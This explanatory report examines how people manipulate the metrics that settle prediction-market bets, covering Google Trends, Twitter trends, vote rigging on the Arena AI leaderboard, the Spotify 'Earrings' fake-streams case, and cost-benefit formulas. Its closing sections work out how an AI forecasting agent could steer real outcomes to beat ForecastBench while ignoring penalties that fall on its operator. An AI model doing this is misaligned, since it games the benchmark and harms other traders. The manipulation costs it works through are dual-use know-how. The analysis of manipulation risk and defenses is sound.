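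The provision on fake followers applies to "anyone," so it covers private individuals. But it prohibits buying fake followers only when they misrepresent the buyer's own influence or importance for a commercial purpose. A bettor who buys them for someone else's account is not exaggerating their own influence. If the account's owner bought them, the rule might apply, depending on whether a court considered the purpose commercial. In either case, selling the followers is illegal if the seller knew or should have known they were fake and if buyers could use them to misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose. A bettor this rule doesn't cover could still be liable under other laws, such as those against fraud and market manipulation.

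## Search volume, trending lists and crowd-voted rankings

Anyone can calculate how many followers or reviews it takes to reach a target. The calculation is harder for search indexes, trending lists and crowd-voted rankings because the publisher runs the raw activity through a formula. A thousand fake searches could raise an index value, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### How Google Trends turns searches into an index

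Google Trends charts how often people search for a term, but it shows an index from 0 to 100 instead of the number of searches. Google explains in its FAQ that it starts with a sample of all searches and drops repeated searches by the same person over a short period. It then divides the searches for the term by all searches in the same place and period, which gives the term's share. Finally, it scales the shares so that the highest one in the chosen window becomes 100. A training page for journalists, Google News Initiative's *google trends understanding the data*, describes this last step as dividing each point by the highest point. If s is the share in a given week,

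index = 100 × s / (highest s in the window).

One spike therefore lowers every other value. The table shows an invented term over five weeks, without and with a burst of extra searches in week 5.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per million | 20 | 24 | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| Index | 50 | 60 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Searches per million, with the burst | 20 | 24 | 40 | 36 | 80 |
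| Index, with the burst | 25 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 100 |

People searched just as much in the first four weeks, but all four values halved.

Suppose a question asks whether week 4 will be at least 80 on this chart, and the platform checks the chart after week 5. Without interference, week 4 is at 90 and the question resolves Yes. Someone who bet on No can lower week 4's value by adding enough searches in week 5 to raise the chart's peak. The peak has to rise just above 36/0.8 = 45 searches per million, so week 5 needs a little over 15 more per million. That is about 15,000 searches in a country that makes a billion a week, or about 150 in a region that makes 10 million.

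A news story in week 5 would have the same effect, so an honest forecaster has to predict the whole window and not just week 4. A question that compares two terms on the same chart avoids this problem, because a spike in either term rescales both lines by the same factor. Whichever term was ahead in week 4 stays ahead.

Manipulating search figures for small regions or obscure terms takes fewer fake searches, but these figures are also a poor basis for forecasting questions. Google shows a zero for terms that very few people search for, and it adds random noise to protect privacy. The noise is most noticeable when there are few searches, so a close question about an obscure term could resolve on noise alone.

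A question must also specify which Google Trends chart settles it. Charts covering 30 days or more use Coordinated Universal Time, while those covering a week or less use the time zone of the reader's device. Rogers, the site's data editor, writes in *15 tips for getting the most out of Google Trends* that the site draws on two datasets, one for the past week and one running from 2004 to three days ago.

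### How far people can move the index

The figures of 15,000 and 150 are for searches that Google counts. A manipulator would have to send more, because Google filters out what it calls "the vast majority of irregular activity." Google doesn't give a detection rate or say how far automated searches have moved an index value, so there is little direct evidence on what manipulation would cost.

Google also says that in rare cases it leaves such searches in the data, because removing them would show the people responsible that it had identified them. This is a reasonable defense for a search engine, but it means Google could detect a manipulator's searches and still publish an index value that settles a forecasting question in the manipulator's favor.

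Researchers have also studied manipulation of autocomplete, the suggestions that appear as someone types a search. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026) cites one such study, *Game of Missuggestions*. Even good evidence about autocomplete would be only a loose guide to Trends. Google bases both on real searches, but it removes autocomplete suggestions that break its policies and adjusts the rest to the user's location and earlier searches. Autocomplete is also a poor resolution source, because this adjustment means two people who type the same letters can see different suggestions.

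### Fake trends on Twitter

A trending list favors topics that are gaining attention quickly, even if other topics get more attention in total. Rogers explains that trending searches on Google are the ones accelerating fastest. If a list ranks terms by percentage growth, a term that goes from 100 searches to 2,000 ranks above one that goes from 100,000 to 150,000, even though the first gained only 1,900 searches and the second gained 50,000.

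A further weakness of Twitter, now X, was that it recalculated its trending list every five minutes without checking whether the posts it had counted still existed. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes how attackers exploited this to put phrases of their choice on the list. (Astroturfing is coordinated activity made to look like spontaneous public support.) Many accounts under one operator's control posted the phrase at about the same time, padded with random dictionary words such as "organize milk frost deposit panel," then deleted the posts, usually within ten minutes.

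The researchers combined a record of every trend in Turkey since 2013 with an archive of 1% of all tweets, which also recorded deletions. The earliest attack they found was in June 2015. Between then and September 2019, they counted 32,895 attacked trends and about 108,000 accounts that took part.

Attacked trends made up 6.6% of Turkey's top-50 trends over those years, but a much larger share of the most visible positions. On an average day in the summer of 2019, they made up 47.5% of the top five trends in Turkey and 26.7% of the top ten. They also made up 19.7% of the top ten worldwide.

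Elmas and colleagues estimate that 94.8% of attacks using hashtags succeeded, though their method would have missed the weakest attempts. It flagged a trend only if the 1% archive held at least four of the deleted posts, which implies roughly 400 posts in all. Attacked phrases typically reached the list about five minutes after the posts went up, compared with 63 minutes for other trends. They stayed for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other trends that entered in the top ten. An attacker could therefore start shortly before a snapshot and still have the phrase on the list when it is taken.

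In 71% of the cases with precise timing, the attackers had deleted every post before the phrase appeared on the list, so anyone who checked the trend would have found none of the posts that created it. Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Of the 1,031 accounts that the researchers examined, 486 had original posts and normal conversations, and the researchers suspect that attackers had taken over most of these.

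Attackers sold this manipulation as a service, sometimes to rival political parties. More than a fifth of the phrases from 2019 advertised betting websites. Those phrases were not meant to win a bet on the trending list, but someone betting on the list could have hired the same attackers.

Twitter also published the number of tweets about each trend. The median was lower for attacked trends (18,000) than for others (27,000), although attacked trends had more surviving tweets in the archive. Elmas and colleagues think Twitter may have excluded suspicious accounts from this count but not from the ranking. If so, a question about tweet volume would have been safer from manipulation than one about a trend's place on the list.

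The researchers reported the attacks to Twitter in July 2019 and June 2020. Twitter acknowledged them, but they were still continuing in February 2021. A follow-up, *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), describes the same pattern of mass posting and quick deletion. The success rates above date from before Twitter became X and may not hold now.

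### How Arena ranks AI models

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. Arena then reveals the models' names. It calls each comparison a battle.

To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a score based on all the battles at once. If model A has score a and model B has score b, the chance that a user prefers A is

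1/(1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A lead of 50 points means that users prefer A about 57% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means about 51%.

Contracts resolve on Arena because "Which company has the best AI model?" is a matter of opinion, and Arena publishes a ranking that anyone can check at a fixed time. Struct's *which company has best ai model end of june* shows a Polymarket contract with about $5 million in volume and 7,380 traders. It resolved on the company whose model ranked highest on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 30 June 2026. If models tied on rank, the higher unrounded score won, so a fraction of a point could decide the payout. Struct's *which company has best ai model end of 2026* shows a contract with the same rules for 31 December and about $10,000 in volume.

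Arena hides models' names to stop people from voting for a favorite, but models have recognizable habits. In a small, informal test, Castle, a bot-detection company, asked Arena similar questions about how to win on Polymarket and noticed that Google's answers often began with "Winning." Two research teams had already studied the problem more carefully.

### How many votes it takes to change the ranking

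In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognize a chosen model from its answers. For most models, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time. The researchers then simulated an attacker on an offline copy of the leaderboard, built from about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker entered prompts, voted whenever the classifier recognized the chosen model, and otherwise abstained.

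| Change in rank | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because Arena picks the models at random. With about 130 models on the list, each appears in roughly one battle in 65.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to use the other 64 battles too. Suppose model A is just behind model B, and the attacker gets a battle between B and a weak model C. A vote for C lowers B's score and can let A overtake B, even though A wasn't in the battle.

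The team tested this on about 1.7 million historical votes covering 129 models. Their method could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of rigged votes. With 20,000 votes, it raised the chosen models by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker used only battles involving the chosen model. Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker enters as a vote, so these figures are comparable with the prompt counts in the table above. The models they promoted, such as Llama-2-13B-Chat, were far from first place, so the results are weaker evidence about contracts on which model ranks first.

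*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of votes needed to change a model's rank grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, so moving a model from second to first would take about 130,000 prompts instead of 45,000. This estimate is rough because the number also depends on how close the two models are.

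The effect of extra votes also depends on how many votes the model already has, and Arena can list a new model after as few as 1,000. Suppose a model has won 60% of 1,000 battles against opponents of equal strength. Fifty extra wins raise its score by about 14 points. If it had won 60% of 20,000 battles, the same fifty wins would raise its score by less than one point. A contract is therefore easiest to manipulate when one of the leading models came out shortly before the ranking is read.

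Fleisig and colleagues also found that an attacker can raise a model's rank without faking opinions, by entering prompts of a kind that the model handles well and then voting honestly. In their simulation on a smaller set of about 100,000 votes, adding battles in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd to 18th place. As few as 500 extra prompts could change a model's rank. Like a paid advertising campaign for account X, this method produces genuine support that would not have existed without the bet.

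### Arena's defenses

At the time of Huang and colleagues' study, Arena already limited how quickly people could vote, screened for bots and suspicious users, and discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. The researchers reported the problem in August 2024 and worked with Arena on further protections. By January 2025, Arena was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

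The same study gives a formula for the cost of an attack:

(number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of prompts × cost per prompt) + cost of the classifier.

With no defenses, an attacker needs only one account and prompts cost almost nothing, so the researchers put the total at about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier. If Arena allowed 100 prompts per account, an attacker who needed 45,000 prompts would need 450 accounts, which would add only about $45 if each cost as little as a ten-cent phone verification. The researchers estimate that rejecting repeated prompts would add much more, about $2.20 per prompt, because the attacker would have to train a new classifier each time. At that rate, 45,000 prompts would cost $99,000.

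Tests of other defenses had mixed results. In Min and colleagues' simulations, suspending users who kept giving the same response removed 80% of the gain from the crudest attack. Their own attack still raised a model by at least six places when votes that contradicted past results were discarded. Huang and colleagues could detect voters with unusual preferences, but not attackers who adapted to the test. Publishing slightly altered scores made those attackers easier to catch, but it also changed the order of the models. If Arena did this, chance would partly decide any contract on which model ranks first.

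Outsiders can't easily tell how strong the defenses are now. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, covers which models qualify and how often they appear, but not logins, voting limits or bot detection. In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues mentioned bot detection as an existing defense, but they knew of no leaderboard that protects against skewed prompts or against developers who submit extra models to improve another model's rank.

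Since 12 May 2026, Arena's rankings have included votes from ordinary chats that Arena turns into battles, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). This probably makes the rankings harder to manipulate, because an attacker has to outweigh many more votes each day.

### Comparing the three metrics

| | Google Trends | Twitter's trending list, 2015–2019 | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity needed | Depends on the region and the peak; the share that gets past Google's filters is unknown | Roughly 400 posts or more in each attack that Elmas and colleagues could detect | 45,000 prompts and 696 votes to go from 2nd to 1st in Huang and colleagues' simulation |
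| What outsiders can see | Only the index | The posts, until the attackers delete them | The scores and a published sample of votes |
| Correction | Google filters most irregular searches but leaves some in | Twitter suspended accounts, but attacks continued for years | Arena screens voters; its speed is unknown |

Twitter's trending list was the easiest of these to manipulate for a single snapshot, because an attack took minutes and left little for anyone to report. An attack on Arena requires tens of thousands of prompts, which gives Arena more chances to notice it before the ranking settles a prediction. Google could investigate a suspicious spike using its full search records, but a forecasting platform sees only a rise in the index, which news could equally have caused.

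Removing the accounts behind an attack doesn't necessarily stop the next one. By July 2020, Twitter had suspended about a quarter of the accounts that Elmas and colleagues identified. Two of the six groups they traced stopped attacking in February 2019, and three new groups started within about two months.

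## Betting outcomes that people have already steered

In June 2026, somebody faked about half a million plays of a song on Spotify, which pushed the song to the top of a chart that people had bet on. Nobody has proved who did it or why. The case is still the clearest public example of a faked online metric deciding a bet.

### What the Spotify contract paid on

Traders in the Kalshi market bet on which artists would have a number one song on Spotify in the United States in June. Under the rules shown on Robinhood's *Who will have a #1 song on Spotify USA in June*, a contract on an artist paid $1 if the artist topped Spotify's daily US chart on any day that month. Solflare's *Who will have a #1 song on Spotify USA in June?* gives the same rule but names Billboard, not Spotify, as the source that verifies the result. Several artists could win, so their prices could add up to more than $1.

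Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* and Benzinga's *Spotify Deleted 500,000 Fake Malcolm Todd Streams* describe the market as a bet on the most-streamed song of the month, but under the actual rules a song needed to lead for only one day. Faking a monthly win would have meant overtaking a rival's total for all of June.

### From 27 June to 1 July 2026

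*‘The Whistleblower’ Explains* (Davies, 2026) gives the fullest account, written by a trader who lost money on the result. Caleb Davies had made more than $1 million on Kalshi and Polymarket, according to *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* (Gil, 2026). Near the end of each month, he bet against artists who seemed to have no chance of reaching number one. Most new music comes out on Fridays, so the chart rarely changes much after the last Friday of the month. He says he would bet a couple of hundred thousand dollars this way to earn a couple of thousand.

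On Saturday 27 June, plays of Olivia Dean's "Man I Need" and Drake's "Janice STFU" rose sharply from the day before, although they normally fall between Friday and Saturday. The whole increase came from the United States, as one would expect if someone were buying plays to win a bet on the US chart.

Davies then checked a similar market on Polymarket, where anyone can see the trades. One account held more than 100,000 contracts on Dean and more than 20,000 on Drake. He traced its username to a Reddit account that had advertised a stream-boosting service four years earlier. He acknowledges that this showed a financial motive but did not prove who was faking the plays.

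Of the roughly 200 songs on both days' charts, 195 lost plays between Saturday 27 June and Sunday 28 June, and four gained. Two of the four were new, smaller songs, and the other two were "Man I Need" and "Janice STFU." Ella Langley's "Choosin' Texas" stayed at number one.

On Monday 29 June, after Spotify published Sunday's figures, Davies warned Spotify and Kalshi. He stood to lose $13,000 if Dean reached number one and $17,000 if Drake did. He asked Kalshi not to pay out until it had investigated. Robert DeNault, Kalshi's head of enforcement, replied that Kalshi would look into suspicious trading but that the main problem was with Polymarket. But both markets depended on the same Spotify chart, so faked plays would affect Kalshi's traders wherever the person responsible had bet.

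Malcolm Todd's "Earrings" won that day, and it was not one of the two songs he had warned about. It had been in the top five for weeks, but its US plays jumped about 70% from Sunday to Monday and it reached number one. Benzinga reports that traders had put Todd's chances below 3% before the surge. They had rated his chances higher at some other point, since an undated price list on Robinhood shows him at 27 cents.

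Monday's chart came out on Tuesday 30 June, and Davies wrote to Kalshi again. He pointed out that Polymarket had no contract on Todd, so anyone who had bet on "Earrings" must have done so elsewhere, and that Kalshi's records would show who held those contracts. DeNault answered six hours later that "only Spotify can verify whether these are genuine numbers" and that other people had suggested plausible innocent explanations. Davies, who lost $4,500, said Kalshi paid out minutes later.

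On Wednesday 1 July, Spotify removed about 523,000 plays from the total for "Earrings". If the song had as many real US plays on Monday as on Sunday, and all the removed plays were from Monday, the 70% jump implies about 750,000 real plays on Monday and a published figure of about 1.27 million. Roughly two in five plays on Monday, the winning day, would then have been fake.

Reports disagree about whether Spotify also corrected Monday's chart. Gil, citing Wired, writes that updated charts moved the song to fourth. The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) also describes a revised ranking. Davies says that the song would have been fourth without the fake plays, but that Spotify never changes past daily charts and still lists "Earrings" as number one for 29 June. Either way, the payout stood, because Kalshi had already paid and its terms for ranking contracts exclude revisions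 made after a contract expires.

### What is known and what is not

Spotify confirmed that the plays were artificial, so that claim does not depend on Davies. Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans* also showed the surge, using separate figures from Kworb, a site that tracks Spotify plays and does not revise them later. In those figures, "Earrings" beat its previous best day by more than half a million plays, almost all of them from the United States.

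Nobody has publicly identified the buyer. Spotify did not say whether the fake plays were related to betting, and Gil found no definitive evidence against Kalshi's traders. There is no suggestion that Todd or his label was involved. People also fake streams to earn royalties or promote a song, so fake plays alone don't prove that someone was trying to win a bet.

The best evidence of a betting motive is the money that went into the contract. Davies says that open interest (the amount held in unsettled contracts) on "Earrings" rose from $2,000 to more than $70,000 in the days before the surge, while other artists who also seemed to have no chance saw no such increase. This suggests somebody expected the song to do well. But every contract has a buyer and a seller, and the total doesn't show who was on either side. DeNault told Davies that Kalshi had seen no evidence of traders benefiting suspiciously.

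The Polymarket account is weaker evidence about "Earrings" because it had bet on Dean and Drake, so its owner could not have made money there from Todd's win. The same person might have held contracts on Todd at Kalshi, or someone else might have had the same idea, but no one has shown either.

Davies also calculated that the jump was an "11.24 sigma event," with odds of about 1 in 77 octillion of happening by chance. Those odds wrongly assume that daily changes in plays follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A popular video or a television appearance can produce a jump far larger than any in a song's recent history. The calculation shows that the rise was extraordinary for this song, but not how likely fraud was.

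Davies had reasons to make Kalshi look bad, since he had lost $4,500 and wanted Kalshi to repay the traders who had lost money. His description of the two other songs, the open interest and the exact timing of the payout rests largely on his own analysis and correspondence. But he raised the alarm before he had lost anything, and Spotify later confirmed his central claim about "Earrings."

### How Spotify, Kalshi and the regulator responded

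Spotify asked Kalshi and Polymarket to remove its logo and make clear that they were not its partners. A source at the company told The Hollywood Reporter that Spotify would add checks before publishing its charts, according to Music Business Worldwide. If those checks catch fake plays before a chart appears, they will protect bettors more than removing the plays afterward can.

Kalshi said it was in touch with Spotify and investigating. By 26 July, according to Davies, Kalshi had stopped listing new Spotify markets but left the July one open. It had also kept the June result and not repaid the losing traders.

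Kalshi appears to have had the power to delay payment. *RANKLIST*, its general terms for contracts on rankings, lets the exchange review an outcome before settlement and delays payment during the review. Kalshi also had not always paid quickly. Davies says that the contract on Olivia Rodrigo, who reached number one in mid-June, paid out only after he reminded Kalshi three days later, and that the one on Michael Jackson took more than a week.

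Paying on the published chart has some justification. If every complaint from a losing trader delayed payment, traders could hold up results they disliked, and DeNault was right that Kalshi could not verify the plays itself. But Davies had sent his first warning before the disputed chart appeared, and Spotify removed the plays within about a day of the payout, so a short delay would have been enough.

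US exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation," as Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* explains. They must also be able to prevent manipulation through surveillance and enforcement. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates them, does not appear to have taken public action over "Earrings," but it did act on other Kalshi contracts. In November 2026, CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* reported that the exchange had paused its markets on what President Trump would say.

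Members of Congress had already introduced a bill, the BETS OFF Act, to ban bets on events whose outcome an individual knows or controls in advance. Gil's examples include military action and the winners of recorded television shows. A song chart doesn't fit that description well because normally no one person controls it. Someone gains control only by buying enough plays, possibly after placing the bet.

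The buyer may have broken the law whatever happens to the exchange. A former lawyer for the US Securities and Exchange Commission told Benzinga that the fake plays might be a federal crime. Garbage Day notes that a Danish court sentenced a man to prison for streaming fraud in 2024, and argues that faking plays carries much greater legal risk than faking likes or followers. So far, no one is known to have been charged over "Earrings."

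### A temperature sensor, a journalist and a war map

A bet's outcome can also depend on a measuring device, a reporter or a map. Buying fake engagement can inflate a follower count, but manipulating any of these would take a different kind of attack.

French authorities investigated whether someone had tampered with a weather device at a Paris airport to win a Polymarket bet on the temperature, according to Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026). The suspicious readings were brief jumps in temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport in April 2026. The contracts paid on the highest temperature of the day, so warming the sensor for a few minutes could have been enough to change the outcome. The investigation does not establish that anyone tampered with the device.

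Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile landed in an open area near Beit Shemesh on 10 March 2026. People had traded more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and an intercepted missile did not count as a strike. That month, bettors who stood to lose urged Fabian to write instead that only debris from an interception had fallen, and some threatened to kill him. He kept his report unchanged and went to the police.

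That attempt would have changed only the evidence, since the missile had already landed. It also shows that requiring a respected news report does not remove the incentive to interfere, because a large enough bet can give someone a reason to threaten a reporter over the wording of a story.

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, publishes a map of the fighting in Ukraine that Polymarket has used to settle questions. On the night of 15 November 2025, shortly before a question about the town of Myrnohrad was due to settle, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance there. The institute removed the edit by the next day and said it was unauthorized. The institute's response confirms that the map was wrong, but not that the person who edited it had placed a bet.

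Editing the map required access to the institute's software, which most bettors lack, but the edit would have cost someone with that access almost nothing. The price of 6,000 fake followers is therefore a poor guide to how secure a source is if one employee can change it.

### Fake polls and a profitable album bet

A fake poll may change what traders expect without changing the result they are betting on. In August 2026, a phony company released fake election polls, and people suspected an attempt to manipulate prediction markets. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that the 21-year-old behind the polls called them a social experiment and denied trying to profit. Kalshi said its markets barely reacted, so it isn't clear that the polls moved the odds much.

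Someone could profit from a fake poll by buying contracts first and selling them once other traders had pushed up the price. A false rumor that a celebrity was about to promote account X would work the same way. The trader would need to sell before the truth came out, because neither the poll nor the rumor by itself adds votes or followers. Someone who buys real votes or fake followers can instead hold the contracts until they pay. The two methods can overlap if people act on the false information, such as by following account X because they believe the rumor.

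A large profit on an unlikely outcome isn't evidence of steering either. In December 2026, a 21-year-old named Caleb said he had won more than $30,000 by betting that Phoebe Bridgers's album *Lost Weekend* would sell more than 110,000 copies, when traders expected weaker sales. The story came from a podcast and reached the music press through Stereogum's *Phoebe Bridgers Weighs In On Kalshi Trader Who Made $30K* (2026). This Caleb appears to be a different person from Caleb Davies.

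Inquisitr's *Phoebe Bridgers says Kalshi trader is 'a great fit' for labels* (2026) describes the trader as good at betting on culture markets. Nothing in it suggests that he bought albums or otherwise influenced the figure. Bridgers also passed on a secondhand story that a company had called record stores to ask about her sales before the numbers were public. Even if that is true, asking early could give someone an information advantage but would not increase sales.

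### What the steered cases have in common

A brief change could decide the bets on the sensor, the map and the Spotify chart. The sensor bet needed one high reading, the map bet one false edit at the right time, and the Spotify bet one good day in June for "Earrings".

Spotify counts plays to make charts and pay royalties, and the institute draws maps to explain a war; neither ran the bets. Their procedures for correcting mistakes may work well enough for those purposes but be too slow for a contract that settles within hours.

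In the Spotify case, the low odds made success especially profitable. A contract bought at 3 cents paid $1, and 523,000 fake plays would have cost roughly €3,900 to €7,800 at the French prices. Low odds also mean that many traders, like Davies, may have bet against the outcome because they considered it almost impossible.

### Why the known cases are probably an undercount

The "Earrings" case came to light because a trader who studied Spotify's figures every day had money at risk. He was already looking for fraud after noticing rises in two other songs, neither of which reached number one. Without his bets, nobody might have noticed those apparent attempts. A market with only small or inattentive traders may have nobody to report manipulation.

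The size of the jump also made the manipulation easier to detect. A song already within 2% of first place could win with a much smaller purchase of fake plays, which would look like an ordinary good day. Streaming services remove fake plays all the time, but outsiders rarely learn which removals affected a bet. Using paid advertising to steer the outcome leaves even less evidence.

Exchanges can see trades that the public can't, but they have a commercial reason to avoid announcing that one of their results was fake. They have only recently begun to disclose what they find. In February 2026, Kalshi suspended an editor who worked for the YouTube creator MrBeast, accusing him of insider trading on about $4,000 of bets. Michigan Public (2026) reports that this was the first time Kalshi had publicly revealed the results of an investigation into market manipulation.

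The public record shows that people have corrupted sources that settle bets, but it gives no basis for calculating how often. The number of accusations is not a reliable estimate, because some will turn out to be wrong.

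## When steering an outcome pays

Steering an outcome pays when the expected gain is larger than the cost of moving the metric plus the expected penalty:

d × V > G × c/s + E.

On the left, d is the rise in the outcome's probability, and V is how much better off the agent is if the outcome happens than if it doesn't. On the right, G is the gap between where the metric would end up on its own and the threshold or rival it must pass. As before, c is the unit price and s is the share of the order still there when the platform reads the metric. E is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what that would cost.

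For someone who holds n contracts, V is n dollars. A forecaster who can still revise a forecast gains more than d × V, because the revision also improves the score. The left side is then the whole improvement in the expected score, converted into its value to the agent.

### How an agent could misjudge the terms

An agent can overestimate its gain by taking credit for an outcome that was likely anyway. If account X has a 60% chance of reaching a million followers unaided and buying followers raises that to 95%, the purchase adds $350 to the expected payout of 1,000 Yes contracts worth $1 each, not $1,000.

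The gap is easy to misread because the profile page shows the current shortfall, not the one at noon tomorrow. Suppose account X has 994,000 followers and will gain an average of 6,500 more by noon, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2,000. It then has a 60% chance of reaching a million. An agent that looked only at the average would see no gap, even though about 2,800 extra followers would raise the chance to 95%. Buying all 6,000 followers missing now would cost more than twice as much and add only the last five percentage points.

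Published prices differ by a factor of ten or more. The 2022 estimate for TikTok followers was at least €1.36 per thousand. Surfshark's *Fake engagement* (2026) gives average advertised prices from two retail sites of $14 to $20 per thousand followers on Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and X, and $78 per thousand YouTube subscribers. The gap could be due to the 2022 figure being a minimum and to retail sites, which may charge a large markup. The calculations below use Surfshark's prices because they are recent and are what a casual buyer would see.

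Survival rates for fake accounts also go out of date. According to NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation 2024*, X removed 50% of the fake accounts that the researchers identified. In the next year's test, only 18% were left after five weeks. A buyer who planned around the older figure would order 12,000 followers to fill a gap of 6,000, but at the newer rate only about 2,200 would be left after five weeks. Someone who buys the day before a snapshot faces much less of this risk.

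The penalty is the hardest term to estimate. The Commodity Exchange Act covers event contracts on exchanges that the CFTC regulates (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*). In August 2026, the CFTC fined former congressman George Santos and banned him from trading for three years for manipulating trades on Kalshi (Dawson, 2026, *CFTC issues fine and trading ban to former Congressman George Santos*). Such cases show what a penalty can be, but its likelihood is unknown because nobody knows how many manipulators escape notice. An AI agent might ignore the penalty entirely, since fines and bans fall on its operator.

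### An account 6,000 followers short

Suppose a trader holds 1,000 Yes contracts on account X and decides to cover the whole gap of 6,000 in case the account stops growing. This raises the chance of Yes from 60% to 95%, with the remaining 5% allowing for late delivery or a purge. The trader's expected gain is $350.

If 80% of purchased followers survived, the trader would need to buy 7,500. They would cost $105 to $150 on Facebook, TikTok, Instagram or X, leaving a profit of $200 to $245 before any penalty. On YouTube they would cost $585, and the trader would lose $235.

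The table shows roughly how many contracts a trader must hold to break even, assuming the same 35-point rise and 80% survival rate, and no penalty.

| Gap | Facebook, TikTok, Instagram or X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 to 43 | 170 |
| 6,000 | 300 to 430 | 1,670 |
| 60,000 | 3,000 to 4,290 | 16,700 |

Even a small risk of punishment can outweigh a small profit. A 1% chance of losing $20,000 has an expected cost of $200, which would take away most or all of the expected profit on 1,000 contracts. A trader with 20,000 contracts expects to gain $7,000, so the same risk hardly matters. A fixed fine therefore deters small manipulators much more than large ones.

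### The fake plays of "Earrings"

At the French prices, the 523,000 fake plays of "Earrings" would have cost €3,900 to €7,800. Music Business Worldwide's *Forget about fake artists* describes an older test order in which $50 bought a little over 10,000 Spotify plays. At that rate, 523,000 plays would cost about $2,600. If a euro is worth $1.15, the two estimates together give a range of about $2,600 to $9,000.

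The buyer may have paid more than that. The chart counted only US plays, and sellers often charge extra for plays from a chosen country. Spotify may also have blocked some plays before they reached the public count, and the buyer would have paid for those too.

Davies reported that open interest in the contract grew from $2,000 to more than $70,000 before the surge. The buyer and seller of a contract together put up $1, so $70,000 probably means 70,000 contracts. If one person held the entire Yes side and paid 3 cents per contract, they staked $2,100 and made $67,900 before the cost of the plays. Subtracting that cost leaves about $59,000 to $65,000, a rough upper bound on the profit from this contract.

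The real figure was probably lower, and could be zero, because the buyer of the plays may have held few or no contracts. A large order would also have pushed the price up. At the 27 cents on Robinhood's list, the same 70,000 contracts would have earned about $42,000 to $48,000 after the cost of the plays. The profit would be lower still if the same person also paid for the surges in the two songs that failed to reach number one.

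The bound depends on how Davies measured open interest. If the $70,000 were only what Yes holders had paid, at 3 cents a contract, they would have held 2.3 million contracts, and the people betting against Todd would have put up almost $2.3 million. That is hard to believe, because trading on all the artists in the market totaled only about $3 million, according to Music Business Worldwide.

The buyer also had to pay before knowing whether the plan would work. Someone with all 70,000 contracts gained $700 for each percentage point added to Todd's chances, so a rise of 4 to 13 points would have covered the cost of the plays. Someone with 7,000 contracts would have needed at least 37 points, and at the highest price, the plays would have cost more than the contracts could pay.

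### A benchmark with 100 questions

An agent that raises the chance of an event from 60% to 95%, and forecasts accordingly, improves its expected Brier score on that question by 0.1925. If the agent is scored on 100 questions, steering this one improves its mean score by about 0.0019, and steering ten such questions improves it by about 0.019.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, professional forecasters on Metaculus score about 0.13 better than someone who answers 50% to everything. In a set of sports questions, prediction markets beat that baseline by only 0.04. Steering ten questions out of 100 would thus improve a forecaster's score by about 15% of the Metaculus gap, or almost half of the sports gap.

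Luck can easily hide the effect of steering one question. If all 100 questions were independent and each had a 60% chance, an honest forecaster's mean score would have a standard deviation of about 0.01 from chance alone. A gain of 0.0019 would be too small to distinguish from that variation, while a gain of 0.019 would be about twice the standard deviation.

The leading entrants on ForecastBench have similar scores. On questions taken from prediction platforms, Cassi AI's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220 in August 2026 and the superforecasters had −0.0173, where lower is better, according to *The copier line*. Steering the outcomes of three questions in 100 would appear to be enough to make up the 0.0047 difference.

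ForecastBench compares each forecast on a market question with the market's own Brier score, much as Foresight Arena does. Steering the outcome improves the market's score too, so at a market price of 60% the agent gains 0.1225 per question instead of 0.1925. To raise its average gain by 0.0047, the agent would have to steer four questions in 100, or ten of the 250 market questions in a ForecastBench round.

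An agent has to steer more questions to overcome a larger lead. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* compared superforecasters with AI systems on the same benchmark. *The copier line* gives its figures as 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system, on an index where higher is better. These convert to adjusted Brier scores about 0.020 apart, and an agent would have to steer 17 questions in 100 to close that gap.

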